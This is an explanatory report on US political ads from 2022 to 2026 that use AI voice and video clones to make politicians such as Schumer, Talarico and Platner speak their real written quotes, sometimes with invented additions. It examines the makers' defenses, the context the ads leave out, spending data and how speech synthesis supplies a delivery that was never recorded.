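# Political ads that put real quotes in AI-generated mouths

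## What is a "deep-not-so-fake" political ad?

A "deep-not-so-fake" political ad uses artificial intelligence (AI) to show a politician speaking words that the politician wrote, or said to a print reporter, but never spoke on camera. US campaigns and party committees released several in 2025 and 2026 to attack opponents. The makers can answer complaints by pointing to the genuine quotation, though the person quoted can truthfully reply that the scene never took place.

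Such an ad is one kind of *deepfake*, a word that people use loosely. Here it means realistic video, audio or imagery, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something no camera or microphone recorded. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of political AI in Taiwan and India, found that journalists and researchers apply the word to anything from non-consensual images of people to everything that generative AI produces. The National Conference of State Legislatures, in a policy summary quoted in WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape* (2026), defines it more narrowly, as media in which people appear to be "doing or saying things they did not actually do or say". That wording is awkward for the ads discussed here, because a politician who posted a sentence online did say it, in the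 ordinary sense of the word. The definition used here is therefore based on the lack of a recording.

The *source quote* is the original words in their original form and setting, such as a social media post or newspaper interview. The *fabricated delivery* is the AI-generated voice, including its tone and timing, and in a video also the face, gestures and setting. A *voice clone* is synthetic speech that software produces from recordings of a person to sound like them. An ad can use a voice clone without showing a moving face.

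### The name and the Reed Awards panel

The name comes from Reed Elman, senior vice president of campaigns at the consulting firm HGCreative. Elman was speaking on a panel of Democratic consultants at the Reed Awards, a prize event for the campaign industry in Charleston, South Carolina. The trade magazine Campaigns & Elections covered the panel in *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the 'Deep-Not-So-Fake'*, which is undated but places the awards "last week". The magazine's event listing, *Charleston Gaillard Center*, gives the awards' dates as March 11 and 12, 2026, so the article appeared in mid-March.

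The article opens with three examples. The first is an ad for the mortgage company Fannie Mae with a clone of President Donald Trump's voice. The second is a video from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, in which an AI version of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, speaks a quote Schumer had given to the news outlet Punchbowl News. The third is a fake radio ad in the voice of Maura Healey, the governor of Massachusetts. Only the Schumer video clearly fits Elman's description. The article leaves out the NRSC's more elaborate video of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. Dale reported for CNN that the lifelike fake talks into the camera for more than a minute.

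Two of Elman's fellow panelists were worried, for different reasons. Megan Sullivan, a partner at GtP Media, thought the small words "AI GENERATED" in the corner of the Schumer video were not enough. Sullivan said its makers were happy to defend the quote as true because "He really said it in print", but would not have made the video if they had had to label it. The video did have a label, so Sullivan presumably meant a compulsory notice that nobody could miss.

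Nicolas Magalhaes, vice president of video creative at SBDigital, objected that the NRSC had used Schumer's face and voice without permission, and feared that politicians would lose "the credibility of your own voice". Magalhaes conceded that editors have long clipped and remixed politicians, "but I think that – at least they actually spoke those words." Magalhaes did not know what rule could solve the problem. The panelists were Democrats talking about a Republican ad, so some of the alarm may be partisan, but this objection would hold whichever party made the video. Deep-not-so-fakes are new in that their makers have only text and must get the performance from somewhere else, whereas an editor who cuts up a recording uses the speaker's own performance.

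Elman predicted "more of those synthetic voiceovers, where they were using real quotes". Synthetic politicians did become more common, but it is much less clear whether the same share of them still speak real quotes. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports a finding by the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, that sponsors had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads through October 11, 2026. That total includes ads with fake scenes and no fake speech. Solender quotes a synthetic Democrat's lines from two ads, and in both the campaign had made the lines up. Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, had an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro thank "big, beautiful data centers" for the ad itself. Ken Paxton's Texas Senate campaign showed Talarico defacing a Bible with crayon and announcing that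 "God was non-binary".

### Two ads that came before the name

Campaign groups were putting print quotes into politicians' mouths well before 2026. In the spring of 2022, Bo Hines, a 26-year-old Republican, was running in a crowded primary for a US House seat in North Carolina. A television ad twice showed him apparently mouthing the words "I'm a lot more liberal on certain social issues." The quote came from a 2017 article in the *Hartford Courant*, a Connecticut newspaper that had interviewed him while he played football at Yale. Anderson covered the dispute for the Raleigh television station WRAL in *Hines' challenge raises question*.

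The Hines campaign did not dispute the words, but complained that they lacked context and that nobody had ever published audio or video of Hines saying them. Some context was missing, since Hines had also called himself a Republican, though not a "social conservative", in the same 2017 article. The campaign said it had sent cease-and-desist letters to several news outlets, including WRAL. WRAL's general manager, Joel Davis, explained why such letters seldom work. The station asks the advertiser to substantiate the ad's claims, and most complaints turn out to be about missing context around claims that are not themselves untrue, so an ad that quotes someone accurately is hard to challenge.

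It is doubtful that this ad was a deepfake. According to the campaign's letter, a voice-over actor had recited the line. Open-source detection software labeled the video "suspicious", but Amanda Sturgill, a journalism professor at Elon University, did not believe the picture was synthetic. Sturgill still thought it misleading, because the makers had slowed the footage of Hines to help make it look as if he was mouthing the words. WRAL's later piece *Can you spot a fake?* (2023) called the image artificially generated and attributed the ad to a primary opponent. The attribution is wrong, and the claim about the image is more confident than the evidence allows. Anderson had traced the ad to Old North PAC, a political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections). The PAC had spent more than $600,000 in two weeks to help Hines's rival Kelly Daughtry, but Daughtry's campaign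 did not control it. Hines won the primary and narrowly lost the general election.

If the campaign's lawyers and Sturgill were right, an actor supplied the voice in the Hines ad and an editor made the lips move, so the delivery was fabricated without AI.

The next ad clearly used AI. In July 2023 Never Back Down, a super PAC (a committee that may raise unlimited money if it stays independent of the candidate), was supporting Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, against Trump for the Republican presidential nomination. Trump had attacked Kim Reynolds, the popular Republican governor of Iowa, in writing on his social network, Truth Social, for staying neutral in the contest. Never Back Down had a voice clone read the attack aloud in a 30-second television ad. The group ran the ad as part of a seven-figure purchase of airtime in Iowa, according to CBS News' *Super PAC supporting DeSantis targets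 Trump in Iowa*. The CBS News reporters thought the voice sounded like "a stilted, somewhat robotic Trump", but the ad did not explicitly tell viewers that it was not him.

*Pro-DeSantis PAC Ad Does NOT Use Real Recording Of Donald Trump's Voice*, Tereszcuk's fact-check for the site Lead Stories, prints both the post and the script, so readers can compare them.

| Part of the post | Trump's post, July 10, 2023 | The voice clone's script |
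|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I love Iowa", then a list of things Trump claims to have done for the state: ethanol, money for farmers, the estate tax, trade deals, its early place in the primary calendar | Left out |
| Reynolds's election | Trump takes credit for opening up the governorship, then: "I ENDORSED her, did big Rallies, & she won." | Same words, with "and" for the ampersands |
| Reynolds's neutrality | "Now, she wants to remain 'NEUTRAL.' I don't invite her to events!" | Same words |
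| Close | "DeSanctus down 45 points!" (a jibe at DeSantis) | Left out |

The script is 35 consecutive words from the middle of the post, so it quotes Trump more strictly than many attack ads quote their targets. But Never Back Down titled the ad "Trump Attacks Iowa" and left out the post's opening sentence, which begins with "I love Iowa". Trump was courting the state while attacking its governor. Readers of the post also infer a tone of voice from the capitals on "ENDORSED" and the sarcastic quotation marks around "NEUTRAL", while listeners to the ad hear whatever tone the software produced.

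Trump's campaign called the ad a "desperate attempt" to deceive the public. Outside experts were milder in *A pro-Ron DeSantis ad used AI to create Donald Trump's voice* (Jacobson and Tuquero, 2023), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, was reminded of a documentary that used AI to read out an email by the late chef Anthony Bourdain in his own voice. Farid called this "ethically dubious but not obviously misleading" and wished that campaigns would stay well away from the line. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, found the ad "not hugely misleading" because it did not twist the message, and estimated that such audio takes at most a few minutes to make. These judgments seem fair as assessments of how the voice compares with the sentences it reads. The omission of "I love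 Iowa" is a separate complaint, which would apply equally if Never Back Down had shown Trump's words on screen without sound.

### Real words, real delivery, and consent

Two questions distinguish these ads from similar ones: whether the person really said or wrote the words, and whether the ad shows the person really delivering them. An ad is also a different case if the person agreed to the use of their voice or face, even when the delivery is wholly synthetic.

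| Ad | Words | Delivery | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff's ad with a clip of Mike Collins (June 2026) | Real, cut short | Real recording | No |
| Old North PAC's Hines ad (2022) | Real, partial | Fabricated, perhaps without AI | No |
| Never Back Down's Trump ad (2023) | Real, excerpted | Fabricated voice | No |
| NRSC's Schumer video | Real | Fabricated voice and image | No |
| Collins campaign's Ossoff video (November 2025) | Invented | Fabricated voice and image | No |
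| Brian Shortsleeve's Healey ad (January 2026) | Invented | Fabricated voice | No |
| Loudoun County Republicans' Spanberger video (February 2026) | Partly invented | Partly fabricated | No |
| Fannie Mae's Trump ad (January 2026) | Written for the ad | Fabricated voice | Yes |

In November 2025, the Georgia Senate campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman, posted a video in which the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff seems to say that he has just voted to keep the federal government shut down. Ossoff did cast that vote, but his commentary in the video was invented, including the claim that he wouldn't know about any harm to farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution column *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025), the campaign wrote the script and animated Ossoff's official Senate portrait. On a phone, the disclaimer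 appeared only after a viewer opened the video to full screen and then tapped away the caption covering it. The columnist first heard of the clip from a friend who was incredulous that Ossoff would say such things.

Seven months later, Ossoff ran an ad with a real recording of Collins. Somebody at a campaign stop had asked Collins whether Trump was in the "Epstein files", the government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Collins had answered, "Yeah, I'm sure he's in there." The ad cut the recording there, leaving out Collins's next words, which were that Trump was in the files because he had been the one telling the FBI about it. In *Did Mike Collins 'admit' that Trump was in the Epstein files?*, Brasch (2026) rated the ad's claim Mostly False for PolitiFact. The clip is authentic but misleading, so the two questions measure fabrication, not fairness. Selective cutting can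 distort a real recording, a fake one, or a printed quote, and it should not count as a problem specific to AI.

Unlike the Schumer video, the Healey ad did not use her own words, although Campaigns & Elections grouped the two together. Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor, posted the ad on the day Healey began her re-election campaign, with a caption saying this was what one of her radio ads might sound like "if she was honest". In the script, which WBUR printed at length, an imitation of Healey boasts of "slapping on excessive fees to fund my climate agenda" and of sending thousands of jobs to Republican states. These boasts are implausible for a sitting governor announcing a campaign, and the caption implies that somebody else wrote them. The ad did not disclose its use of AI, as NHPR's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026) noted,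 though the campaign confirmed it when reporters asked.

Shortsleeve's spokesperson called the ad a parody but insisted that there was "nothing funny or fake about its substance". This defense differs from the one available to the NRSC, though the two are easy to confuse. Shortsleeve's campaign was claiming that the facts about Massachusetts were true, but a statistic about job growth may be correct even though Healey never bragged about it. The makers of a deep-not-so-fake claim that the *attribution* is true, meaning that the politician really did express the thought.

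Some ads mix the classes within a single video. In February 2026 the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, took footage of the state's Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, replying to Trump's State of the Union address and inserted AI-generated shots in which she seems to talk of "working hard to bring in commie socialist Marxism" (Reuters, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026). The wording is so crude that many viewers would surely see the joke, but the method would work equally well with a subtler script, and the genuine footage around an invented line makes it somewhat more believable. This video is easy to confuse with another Spanberger fake the committee released that month, in which she promises, with a sinister smile, never to take your guns. Thompson (2026), in *Republican Committee Published Fake AI Campaign Video*, established that an AI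 tool made the second video by animating two still portraits from 2023, so it contains no real footage of her speaking.

A deep-not-so-fake can also mix real and invented words. The synthetic speaker may recite a source quote and then say something that appears in no source quote, called *added remarks* in this report. Added remarks are invented just as the Ossoff script was, even when real quotes surround them.

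Viewers cannot tell from the performance whether the words are really the candidate's, because the software can generate either kind of ad. AI versions of Talarico have now appeared in both. The one in the NRSC's ad recites social media posts that he wrote years earlier, according to Reuters, while the one in Paxton's ad recites a script by his opponents. To find out whether the words are his, a voter has to look for the source outside the ad.

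The Fannie Mae ad differs from the others because it was made with consent. In January 2026 the company, which buys mortgages from banks and has been under government control since the Great Recession, ran a one-minute ad in which Trump's voice promises an "all new Fannie Mae". D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *An AI-generated version of Trump's voice is used in ad* that the voice was a clone reading a text, used with the administration's permission. An on-screen line told viewers, "The audio of President Trump is AI-generated and used with permission." Trump posted the ad on his X account eight months later, according to The Daily Beast. The script has no known source quote, so the ad is not a deep-not-so-fake in Elman's sense. But attribution is mostly not a concern here, because the president's administration authorized the message and he later shared it himself.

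Daepp and colleagues would classify the Fannie Mae ad differently, by whether its use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether it promotes or disparages the person shown. By those criteria, the ad's use of AI is obvious and its purpose is promotional. They found that creators in India often made the AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risks. The criteria capture a good deal about motive, but they don't cover whether the words are real, which is how the Schumer and Ossoff videos differ.

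The closest authorized equivalent of a deep-not-so-fake ad is an audiobook. D'Innocenzio notes that Melania Trump, the first lady, used technology from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs to help narrate the audio version of her memoir. The synthetic voice reads words she had published under her own name, much as Never Back Down's clone read her husband's post. But she chose the passages, since it was her book, and she had agreed to the voice.

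## What did the Schumer, Talarico and Platner ads show, and what had the three really said?

The NRSC released the three main deep-not-so-fakes, attacking Schumer in October 2025, Talarico in March 2026, and Graham Platner, a Democrat running for the Senate in Maine, in April 2026. All three men had said or written the words that the NRSC quoted. The AI Schumer speaks only the source quote, so the NRSC invented only the delivery. The AI Talarico also makes six remarks that appear in none of Talarico's posts, and those are harder to defend than anything the NRSC cut.

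### Schumer's six words

The Schumer ad came out on October 17, 2025, the 17th day of a federal government shutdown. Senate Democrats had by then voted down a Republican funding bill ten times. The ad's source quote, "Every day gets better for us," came from an article Punchbowl News published on October 9. It was the start of a longer answer, according to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). Schumer then said that Democrats had planned well ahead because they knew health care would be the main issue when September ended. He said Republicans had expected threats and trickery to make Democrats give in within a day or two. Punchbowl published his answer as text, with no audio or video.

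The NRSC printed the ad's script in its press release. The 30-second video opens with the AI Schumer saying the line. A narrator says that Schumer thinks playing with people's livelihoods is "just a game." The AI Schumer then repeats the line, this time in answer to a question about the shutdown, and the narrator asks, "Really Chuck, how's that?" In the real news clips that follow, reporters describe military families waiting in line and control towers shutting down, White House officials warn of lapsing food aid, and Republican senator Ted Cruz accuses Democrats of wanting free health care for "illegal aliens." The AI Schumer then smiles while the narrator says that the shutdown "is making things worse across America, and Democrats love it."

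Schumer answered the narrator's question in his next words to Punchbowl, which explained why he thought each day was going better. The NRSC replaced that explanation with clips of hardship, but the cut does not reverse his meaning. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), also interpreted his remark as suggesting that a longer shutdown would help Democrats politically. He said it while federal workers were missing paychecks, so he could expect his opponents to use it.

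The ad's repetition of Schumer's sentence and its closing grin have no source. The sentence appears once in print, and nobody published a picture of his face as he said it. Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, still called the comment "smug" and said that voters deserved "to see and hear Schumer's bragging themselves." A reader could fairly find the sentence boastful, but in the rest of the answer Schumer seems to be explaining his tactics more than gloating over unpaid workers. He may have said it in either spirit. The Associated Press described the grin as "some artistic license," which seems right but fits badly with the NRSC's account of the ad as simply "visualizing" a comment.

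Trump had already posted an apparently AI-generated video of Schumer on the eve of the shutdown, in which Schumer swears and says that nobody likes Democrats anymore. The words in that video were fake too, and NPR's reporters thought that the video and other early examples were easy to recognize as fake.

### Talarico's posts and the remarks between them

Talarico is a Texas state representative, a former teacher and an aspiring Presbyterian minister. He won the Democratic nomination in early March 2026, and Republicans immediately began circulating his old statements. The NRSC released its ad on March 11, giving it first to a conservative outlet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

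In the 85-second ad, an AI-generated Talarico in a blazer and open-collared shirt beams in front of a Texas flag and reads out five passages from his posts, which also appear on screen. Four of the passages date from 2021 and one from 2013, according to Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*. A narrator announces "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets" at the start and uses almost the same words at the end.

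Unlike the Schumer ad, this frame shows viewers that the words began as written posts, but it doesn't show who is reading them. Famous people sometimes read their own posts, or insults about themselves, aloud for comic videos, so a viewer who missed the small AI label could think Talarico had agreed to do the same.

The NRSC published a transcript of this ad as well, which makes it possible to separate the posts from the rest.

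| What the AI Talarico reads | Words | Added remarks | Second voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country" | 12 | "Oh I remember this one" before it; "So true, so true" after it | "White men" |
| His office is the first in the Capitol to put pronouns on its business cards | 43 | "Oh I love this one too!" before it | None |
| Christians used scripture to justify bullying trans children, and he told them that "God is non-binary" | 20 | "Oh this one is touching" before it | "#txlege", a hashtag for the Texas legislature |
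| "There but for the grace of God go I", on how he too might have become radicalized | 48 | "Should have been a preacher" after it | "White boy" |
| He was the only teenage boy at a Planned Parenthood march in 2004 | 20 | "Oh and best for last!" before it | None |

The AI Talarico speaks 173 words. Of these, 143 come from Talarico's posts, and the other 30, slightly more than one in six, are added remarks that are not his.

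The transcript seems to be slightly incomplete, so these figures may be off by a word or two. Dale heard "oh, this one is so touching," with a "so" that the NRSC left out. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*, by the Democratic strategist Max Flugrath, mentions an echo of the word "pronouns" and a scream after the final post, neither of which is in the transcript. TikTok users put the scream on clips of embarrassing failures. Flugrath also noticed that the on-screen posts cover the AI Talarico's mouth as he reads. He thought this was meant to make Talarico seem strange and hard to read, though it would also help hide any mismatch between lips and sound.

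The short added remarks make Talarico seem to be speaking in 2026. In "Oh I remember this one" he seems to be looking back at old posts, and in "So true, so true" he seems to agree with them on rereading. As a result, posts that were five and thirteen years old sound like views he enthusiastically endorses today.

In a *New York Times* interview after the March 2026 primary, quoted by the Texas Tribune (2026), Talarico stood by the principles that racism is wrong and that trans people deserve dignity and equality, but added, "I probably would have said them differently." So the NRSC was right to imply that he had not renounced these views, but it had no basis for showing him delighted with how he had put them. One of the remarks it added, that he "should have been a preacher," is also odd because he is training for the ministry.

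Reuters described the second voice as a whisper, and Flugrath described it as deep and hollow. Its first words, "white men," come straight after a sentence about *radicalized* white men. The NRSC also dropped "radicalized" in its press release, which summarized the post as "calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat." Viewers of the ad hear the whole sentence, so strictly speaking the quote is intact, but repeating "white men" without the adjective makes it sound like an attack on all white men.

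### What the posts said in their original setting

Where the Texas Tribune quotes the same posts as the ad, the wording matches the transcript except for punctuation and capitals. The NRSC does not appear to have altered any sentence, but it did break up a thread, which changed how part of it sounds.

Talarico posted the line about radicalized white men after three mass shootings that targeted Black, Latino and Asian Americans. His next post linked to a CNN article about a Department of Homeland Security report from Trump's first term that found white supremacist extremists to be the deadliest domestic terror threat. In the same thread, in the passage beginning "There but for the grace of God go I," Talarico says that, as a white man, he is susceptible to "the same radicalization" as the attackers, and that he was lucky in what people taught him as a child.

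The ad puts two posts about trans Texans between these passages, so by the time the AI Talarico says "the same radicalization," a listener has probably forgotten what "the same" refers to. Without the shootings as context, a remark about how easily a young man can fall into violent extremism could sound like an apology for being white, and the second voice's "white boy" encourages that reading.

The NRSC also left out that Talarico blamed online platforms whose algorithms lead users from jokes to white nationalist propaganda. But it cut material that might well have hurt him, too. The thread promoted his legislation to teach diversity, equity and inclusion in Texas schools and to make larger districts hire an officer for it, and Governor Greg Abbott was already attacking him over that.

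Unusually for a source quote, "God is non-binary" comes from a post reporting something Talarico had said aloud. He said it on the floor of the Texas House in 2021, while opposing a bill to make students play on the school sports teams that matched their biological sex. He later said that he had meant to be provocative and that his point was that God is beyond gender. The NRSC may well have been able to use a real recording of this line. Instead, it used an AI rendering of the post, so the speaker has the same clothes and cheerful mood as for the other four quotes.

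In the press release, NRSC spokesperson Samantha Cantrell accused Talarico of "advocating for open borders," but none of the five passages in the ad mentions the border. During the campaign, he usually said the border should be like a front porch, with a welcome mat out front and a lock on the door.

### Platner's Reddit comments, with and without a clone

Platner, an oyster farmer and Marine veteran, was running against Maine's governor, Janet Mills, in the Democratic primary to challenge Republican Senator Susan Collins. In October 2025 reporters had found old Reddit comments of his, including homophobic slurs and a 2013 remark that women should "take some responsibility for themselves" and not get so drunk that they have sex they did not intend. He apologized. According to NOTUS's *Janet Mills Is Targeting Graham Platner's Reddit History*, he attributed the comments to trauma from his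 service in Afghanistan and said he no longer believed what he had written.

The NRSC's April 2026 ad shows a shirtless, AI-generated Platner reading posts that the real Platner made 10 to 15 years earlier, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026), an article for the conservative site The Daily Signal, describes the ad slightly differently, with the figure hunched over a laptop and typing nonstop while a narrator who sounds much like Platner reads the comments aloud.

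If Caldwell is right, the scene is closer to the truth than the Talarico one, since Platner typed those words rather than saying them to a camera. But the bare chest probably alludes to a tattoo he got as a young Marine, which resembled a Nazi symbol. He has since covered it up and said he had not known what it meant. Neither article quotes the script, so it is unclear whether the AI Platner comments on his posts as the AI Talarico does. Ron Schmidt, a political scientist at the University of Southern Maine, remembered the makers calling it "a dramatic reenactment or whatever," so they seem to have reused the Texas ad's framing.

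By then, Mills had been attacking Platner over the same posts for weeks without using an AI clone of him. In her first ad, from mid-March, several women who support her read his comments about rape and react to them, and one calls him a bully. The Maine Wire (2026) reported that in another ad, a woman named Betsy, who says she was raped while serving in the Army, reads his posts and calls him "unacceptable." Viewers could hardly mistake the women's disgust for Platner's own attitude.

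Even so, the first Mills ad may fake Platner's delivery in the older way, with an actor instead of AI. The Bangor Daily News reported in March 2026 that the ad also features "a voiceover actor portraying Platner" who reads the posts aloud. AP's *Mills and Platner spar over attack ad* calls this person a narrator. If the actor was playing Platner, Mills's campaign did roughly what Old North PAC did to Bo Hines in 2022.

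The ad that Mills released about a week later is the more troubling comparison. A voice-over reads some of the Reddit comments, and the ad also uses Platner's real remark to *The New Yorker* that he had made online comments he is "not ashamed of." The Bangor Daily News pointed out that he was talking about different comments from the ones in the ad. He had told *The Advocate* that his use of homophobic slurs was "indefensible."

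Mills's ad is very close to the NRSC's "So true, so true." Both make a politician seem to approve, today, of old posts that his opponents chose. Mills's campaign used something Platner had really said, while the NRSC made up the approving remarks. Mills's ad was arguably the more misleading of the two, because Platner had disowned much of what he wrote and Talarico broadly stood by his views. But voters can look up the *New Yorker* interview to see what Platner was referring to, whereas the AI Talarico's asides have no source to check.

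Platner answered Mills with his own ad, in which he said, "These are words and statements I abhor," and asked voters not to judge him by the worst thing he had said online, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maine Senate hopeful Graham Platner responds to attack ad*. So when the NRSC released its AI Platner in April, real footage of him rejecting those posts already existed.

After Mills suspended her campaign, outside groups supporting Collins bought large amounts of airtime for ads about Platner's posts, the Bangor Daily News reported. In Collins's own ads, voters read the comments and gave their opinions, much as in Mills's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Collins rolls out ad campaign targeting Platner's controversies*. The NRSC used AI again in late May, in an ad about newly found Reddit posts in which Platner had made sexual comments about portable toilets. The New York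 Post's *Republicans needle Graham Platner with devastating AI porta potty ad* (2026) was plainly favorable to the ad. Collins's campaign distanced itself from the technique, saying that the April ad was not one of its own and that Collins wanted AI ads to be clearly labeled and not "materially deceptive."

### The NRSC's defense and the targets' replies

The NRSC has defended these ads in nearly the same way each time. "These are Chuck Schumer's own words," Rodriguez told NPR. He said Schumer wished people did not know about them and that the video let voters "see and hear how proud he is of his shutdown." Five months later, Rodriguez told Dale that Democrats were panicking after "hearing James Talarico's own words." A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that all the committee had done with the words was "visualize them for voters using a modern tool."

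The committee's defense, that the words were real, fully answers the charge of misquotation for the Schumer ad. No one has shown that the NRSC misreported any of his words. But the defense does not support the claim about pride, which would need evidence of how Schumer spoke. It also fails for 30 of the AI Talarico's words, and when Dale asked about those, the same person had no comment.

Rodriguez also argued that objecting is pointless. After the Schumer ad drew criticism, some of it from reporters at conservative publications, Rodriguez wrote on X, "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose." Rodriguez told the Associated Press that the use of AI would stay within "legal and ethical parameters" but did not specify the ethical ones.

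None of the three targets seems to have denied the quotes. Schumer's office did not respond to NPR. Talarico's campaign objected to the technology in only one of two versions of its statement. Spokesperson JT Ennis told the Washington Examiner that Republicans were lobbing "stale attacks to mislead Texans," and told Dale that they were "making deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans." Platner said he was not surprised and that AI was going to be "weaponized in political campaigns."

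Flugrath recommended that candidates reply more boldly by standing by the words. Talarico had done this when Senate Republicans circulated a real clip of him comparing Christ to a deported immigrant. He reposted it with the comment "I approve this message," and by Flugrath's account his post did six times as well as theirs. This is good advice for a genuine recording, and it would probably work for the Schumer ad too if Schumer were willing to repeat the boast. It is riskier with the Talarico ad, because Talarico would also be approving the asides, and explaining which sentences were his would draw more attention to "radicalized white men."

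### How common such ads were in 2026

Other Republican groups soon used the same defense for ads that didn't keep to real quotes. Front Line Action, a super PAC, ran an ad against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, with an AI-generated scene of him playing a board game whose cards carry slogans such as "Death to America." Solender noted that the group maintained the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in documented reporting about him and his associates. A reader could check the NRSC's claim about Schumer in a minute by finding the Punchbowl article. "Grounded in" is a much looser standard, and reporting about El-Sayed and his associates can include statements by other people.

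Paxton's later ad with the crayoned Bible alters a real remark. In 2021 Talarico told a committee that modern science recognizes six biological sexes, and listed the chromosomal variations found in intersex people, who do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. He was asking how a school sports bill would treat intersex children, according to The Texas Tribune. In the ad, the AI-generated Talarico has God say "let there be six genders." Viewers who had seen the genuine quotes in March could easily mistake this line for another real one.

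With few exceptions, Democrats had not used AI in ads by mid-April, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), and the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude. The exceptions that reporters have described show invented scenes that nobody would mistake for a real quotation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California posted a video of Trump and his officials crying in handcuffs, and Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, released one in which he beats Trump in a boxing ring. The closest Democratic equivalent to the NRSC's ads is therefore Mills's use of a voice actor against another Democrat. A Democratic group could use the NRSC's method against any Republican with a long history of posting.

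The Wesleyan Media Project tracked AI-generated ads through the campaign, and its totals rose quickly. It had found 33 by May, according to its early September release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The party shares and labeling rate for the project's October count come from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The last row below comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short item that credits the journalism institute Poynter.

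| Count | AI-generated ads | Spending | Share of ads from Republican side | Ads without an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Through October 11, 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 73% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

The project had identified less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 election cycle. The 81% and 90% figures probably count different things, because a real increase that large in the final weeks would have required Republicans to release about 200 more ads and everybody else none.

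The Wesleyan Media Project does not count real-quote ads separately, so none of this shows how common they were. It finds AI ads of every kind through AI labels, news reports and staff checks, and takes the spending figures from estimates by the tracking company AdImpact. Its definition of a deepfake, like that of the National Conference of State Legislatures, leaves unclear whether an ad with an accurate quotation would count as one.

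The NRSC's ads may also account for very little spending. The committee posted the Schumer video on X and YouTube, where posting is free, and most people who heard of it did so through news coverage. Real-quote ads have probably been a small part of the $187 million, but they have been discussed far more than their cost would suggest.

Pollsters have also tended to overlook ads that put real quotes in AI-generated mouths. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants reported in October that 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to show an opponent "saying something they never actually said." Greenwood rightly cited this as a sign of public hostility to deepfakes. But the Schumer ad used his real words, so the poll doesn't show whether those voters would object to it, or how strongly.

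### The results in Texas and Maine

Talarico beat Paxton in November and became the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). Platner won his primary in June but withdrew after a sexual assault allegation. His replacement, Troy Jackson, defeated Collins (Viviani, 2026, *Troy Jackson defeats Susan Collins in Maine Senate race*).

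The poll and election results are weak evidence that the ads failed. Flugrath argued along those lines about the Schumer video in March, citing an NBC News poll from the week after its release in which 52% of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown and 42% blamed Democrats. But most of the voters in that poll had presumably never seen the video. Texans saw many other ads about Talarico, including several AI ones with invented words, and he might have won by more without the NRSC's. Platner was off the ballot by November because of an allegation about his conduct, so his absence doesn't show what voters thought of his posts.

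## What has to be invented to turn a written quote into a speaking video?

Punchbowl News published Schumer's quote "Every day gets better for us" and the explanation that followed it, but readers could not tell how fast he spoke, which word he stressed or whether he smiled. Anyone who makes a video of him saying the line has to choose those details or let software supply them.

### How text becomes a talking face

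Researchers usually divide the work between two kinds of AI model. A speech model takes the text and a numerical representation of the target's voice, computed from recordings, and generates audio. A video model takes that audio and one or more images of the target, and generates video of the face, and often the body, moving in time with the speech.

According to *Emotional Text-To-Speech Based on Mutual-Information-Guided Emotion-Timbre Disentanglement* (2025), some text-to-speech systems try to match a speaker's timbre, emotion and prosody from a few seconds of speech. *Timbre* is the quality that makes a person's voice recognizable whatever they are saying. *Prosody* is the pitch, stress, rhythm and pauses of speech, which convey attitude. A senator's timbre is easy to find because hours of his speeches are online. But if he only wrote a sentence, or said it to a print reporter, none of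 those recordings contains his prosody for that sentence.

Some recent systems let the user set the prosody separately. *E3-System* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that accepts either a plain-language description of a speaking style or a sample recording of it, and applies that style while keeping the target's timbre. If the user gives only a description, the system finds suitable examples to imitate in a thousand-hour collection of emotional speech. If someone asked such a system to make a senator sound smug, the speech would have the senator's timbre, but the smug delivery would probably be copied from a recording of someone else.

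This control is imperfect. Huang and colleagues still see a gap in voice cloning between the meaning a user intends and the sound that comes out. *DisCo-Speech* (2025) reports good results for styles such as storytelling, which depend mostly on rhythm and speed. Intense emotion is harder to copy because it also changes a person's timbre. A rival system that was slightly better at expressive prosody kept less of the target's own voice. The 2025 paper on emotional speech addresses a different limitation, the use of one mood for a whole sentence. Its method predicts emotion for each speech sound, so the feeling can build or fade.

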